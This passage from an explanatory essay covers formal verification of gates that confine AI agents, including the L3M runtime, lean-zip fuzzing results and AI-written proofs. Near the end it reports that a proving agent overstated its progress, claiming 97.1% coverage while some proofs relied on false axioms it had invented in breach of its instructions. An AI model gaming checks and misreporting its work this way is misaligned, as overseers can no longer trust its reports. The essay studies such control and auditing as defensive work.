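Once there is a theorem, testing is mainly for finding a false assumption, not for estimating how often the gate errs. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. One of its theorems guarantees that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the testing agent would not know the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours.

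In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes. When $n$ was $2^{64}-1$, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then read far more data into them. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which no theorems covered. A 156-byte file could have a header listing a size of several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

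Each bug pointed to a different repair. In the `/work` example, suppose the agent somehow changes `/etc/hosts`. The developer can replay the run in the model and look for the first event at which the program and the model differ:

| Finding | What failed |
|---|---|
| The run satisfies $\mathrm{Safe}$, but people still consider it harmful | The formal property |
| The run violates $\mathrm{Safe}$, and the model can produce it | An axiom, the proof or the proof checker |
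| The program loaded code that the gate had not checked | The list of ways around the gate |
| The program's own code did something the model does not allow | Refinement |
| Linux, the hardware or another process behaved unexpectedly | A named assumption |
| An approved replacement gate admitted the tool | The rule for gate changes |

According to the newsletter Computer Things, bugs in the prover are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong, so the developer should usually look elsewhere first, and the specification is a good candidate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The software's encoder for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM had a defect because its formal specification did not match the published standard. Published test vectors, trials with other implementations and human review of the specifications caught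 the defects that the proofs missed.

### Grading each claim instead

L3M does not aim for one theorem about the whole system. Eisenach and colleagues instead prove properties of individual checks and grade each claim by what its proof uses: the kernel alone, compiled code, or a named assumption. Software computes the grade from the proof, so a developer cannot improve it by rewording the claim. These are four of L3M's main claims:

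| Claim | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of its directories | The kernel | Symbolic links, which a run-time check handles |
| The runtime issues only the tokens that an agent's permissions allow | The kernel | Forged tokens, which the build prevents without a proof |
| An admitted sealed program uses only approved building blocks | The kernel | Anything beyond the blocks it names directly; the process that loads it |
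| An edit can be undone exactly | The kernel and an assumption about Git, the version-control system | Effects that have already left the computer |

L3M depends on Linux, Git, the network and a model provider, and a theorem about the whole system would need a model of each. Its agents also keep adding tools. A developer can instead strengthen one claim at a time, so a stalled proof does not delay the others. Readers can also see which claims depend on an assumption they doubt.

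The weakness is that individually correct checks can fail in combination, as with the tool that creates links and the tool that writes through them. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they argue for the combination of their checks without proving it, and that they have no proof that a malicious Lean source file is harmless while the runtime loads it. The safety of the whole system would therefore depend on more than the kernel, even if every claim on the list rested on the kernel alone. The grade also depends on the version of Lean. L3M uses version 4.32.0, and the fault behind Trail of Bits' false proof affects every stable version up to 4.33.1. This doesn't make any L3M theorem false, but it is a reason to check the proofs again with a repaired version.

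The objection justifies the full sequence of stages for one narrow property, such as never writing outside `/work`. Ebner's result shows that a theorem about every reachable state is feasible for a small, self-contained program. A graded list is more realistic for the other properties L3M is meant to guarantee, and the same runtime could have both.

Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, with three attempts at each. The agent solved 41.7% of the tasks when it had a shell and no review of its actions. It solved 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or had limited in advance, and 24.3% when it also could not write its own tools, a difference of one task. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks off, but L3M's developers had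 not yet tuned their system, so the restrictions do not explain that whole gap.

### What the proofs now cost

Until recently, writing the proofs took too much work for most projects to follow this sequence. AI agents have greatly reduced that work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and had an agent write new ones. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them on the first attempt, in an average of 321 seconds each. At that rate, 200 lemmas for the `/work` example would take about 18 hours.

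Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) applied their system to code already in use (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*). It wrote the internal specifications and proofs for Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses, and the proofs for an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports the verification of xv6, a small operating-system kernel, at the machine-code level.

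| Work | What people supplied | What agents produced | Recorded effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Definitions and lemma statements | Proofs of 4,257 lemmas | 380 hours of model time, on a subscription |
| Sun and colleagues, Curve25519-dalek | Public contracts, a trusted library and the order of the proofs | Internal specifications and proofs | 11.4 hours, 467 dollars |
| Sun and colleagues, ChaCha20 | A formal version of the published standard | Proofs | 15 minutes, 4 dollars |
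| *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* | More than 6,000 prompts | Proofs about the xv6 kernel | 102 days, 2,153 agent hours, under 3,000 dollars in subscriptions, plus rented computers |
| Ebner | Guidance from one researcher | About 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 of Lean | Four weeks |

Three people had earlier spent five months verifying Curve25519-dalek by hand. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with 11.4 hours, because the five months are calendar time and the 11.4 hours exclude everything people prepared beforehand. They also chose favorable libraries. Even so, these results greatly reduce the effort needed for the soundness proof, the invariant and, increasingly, refinement. *Specula* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute for a refinement proof, in which agents write models of real systems, search them for errors and compare them with recorded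 runs, at a median cost of 57 dollars per system across 48 systems.

The cost of writing the formal property has not fallen as much. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that an agent can write formal specifications for a C program in about 28 minutes for 62 cents. These specifications help verify an existing program, but they cannot determine whether an agent should be allowed to write through a hard link. In *SWE-Proof*, agents given a specification used about 14% fewer input tokens with one verifier than agents that had to write their own. That figure excludes the work of preparing the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that when verified code is cheap, specification and review become the bottleneck.

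The audit may need even more care than before, because agents produce so much to audit. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust. For example, the agent in an early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had proved 97.1% of what Curve25519-dalek required. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of them false, and that 5 others broke neighboring parts of the library. One invented axiom was that any string of bytes correctly encodes any point on the curve.

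The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced that rule. A program enforced only the rule against changing the specification, which held for all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks for the other rules. These checks are easy to run, but they catch only the kinds of cheating that someone has anticipated. People must still judge whether the permitted axioms are true and whether the list of ways around the gate is complete, and decide who may replace the gate.
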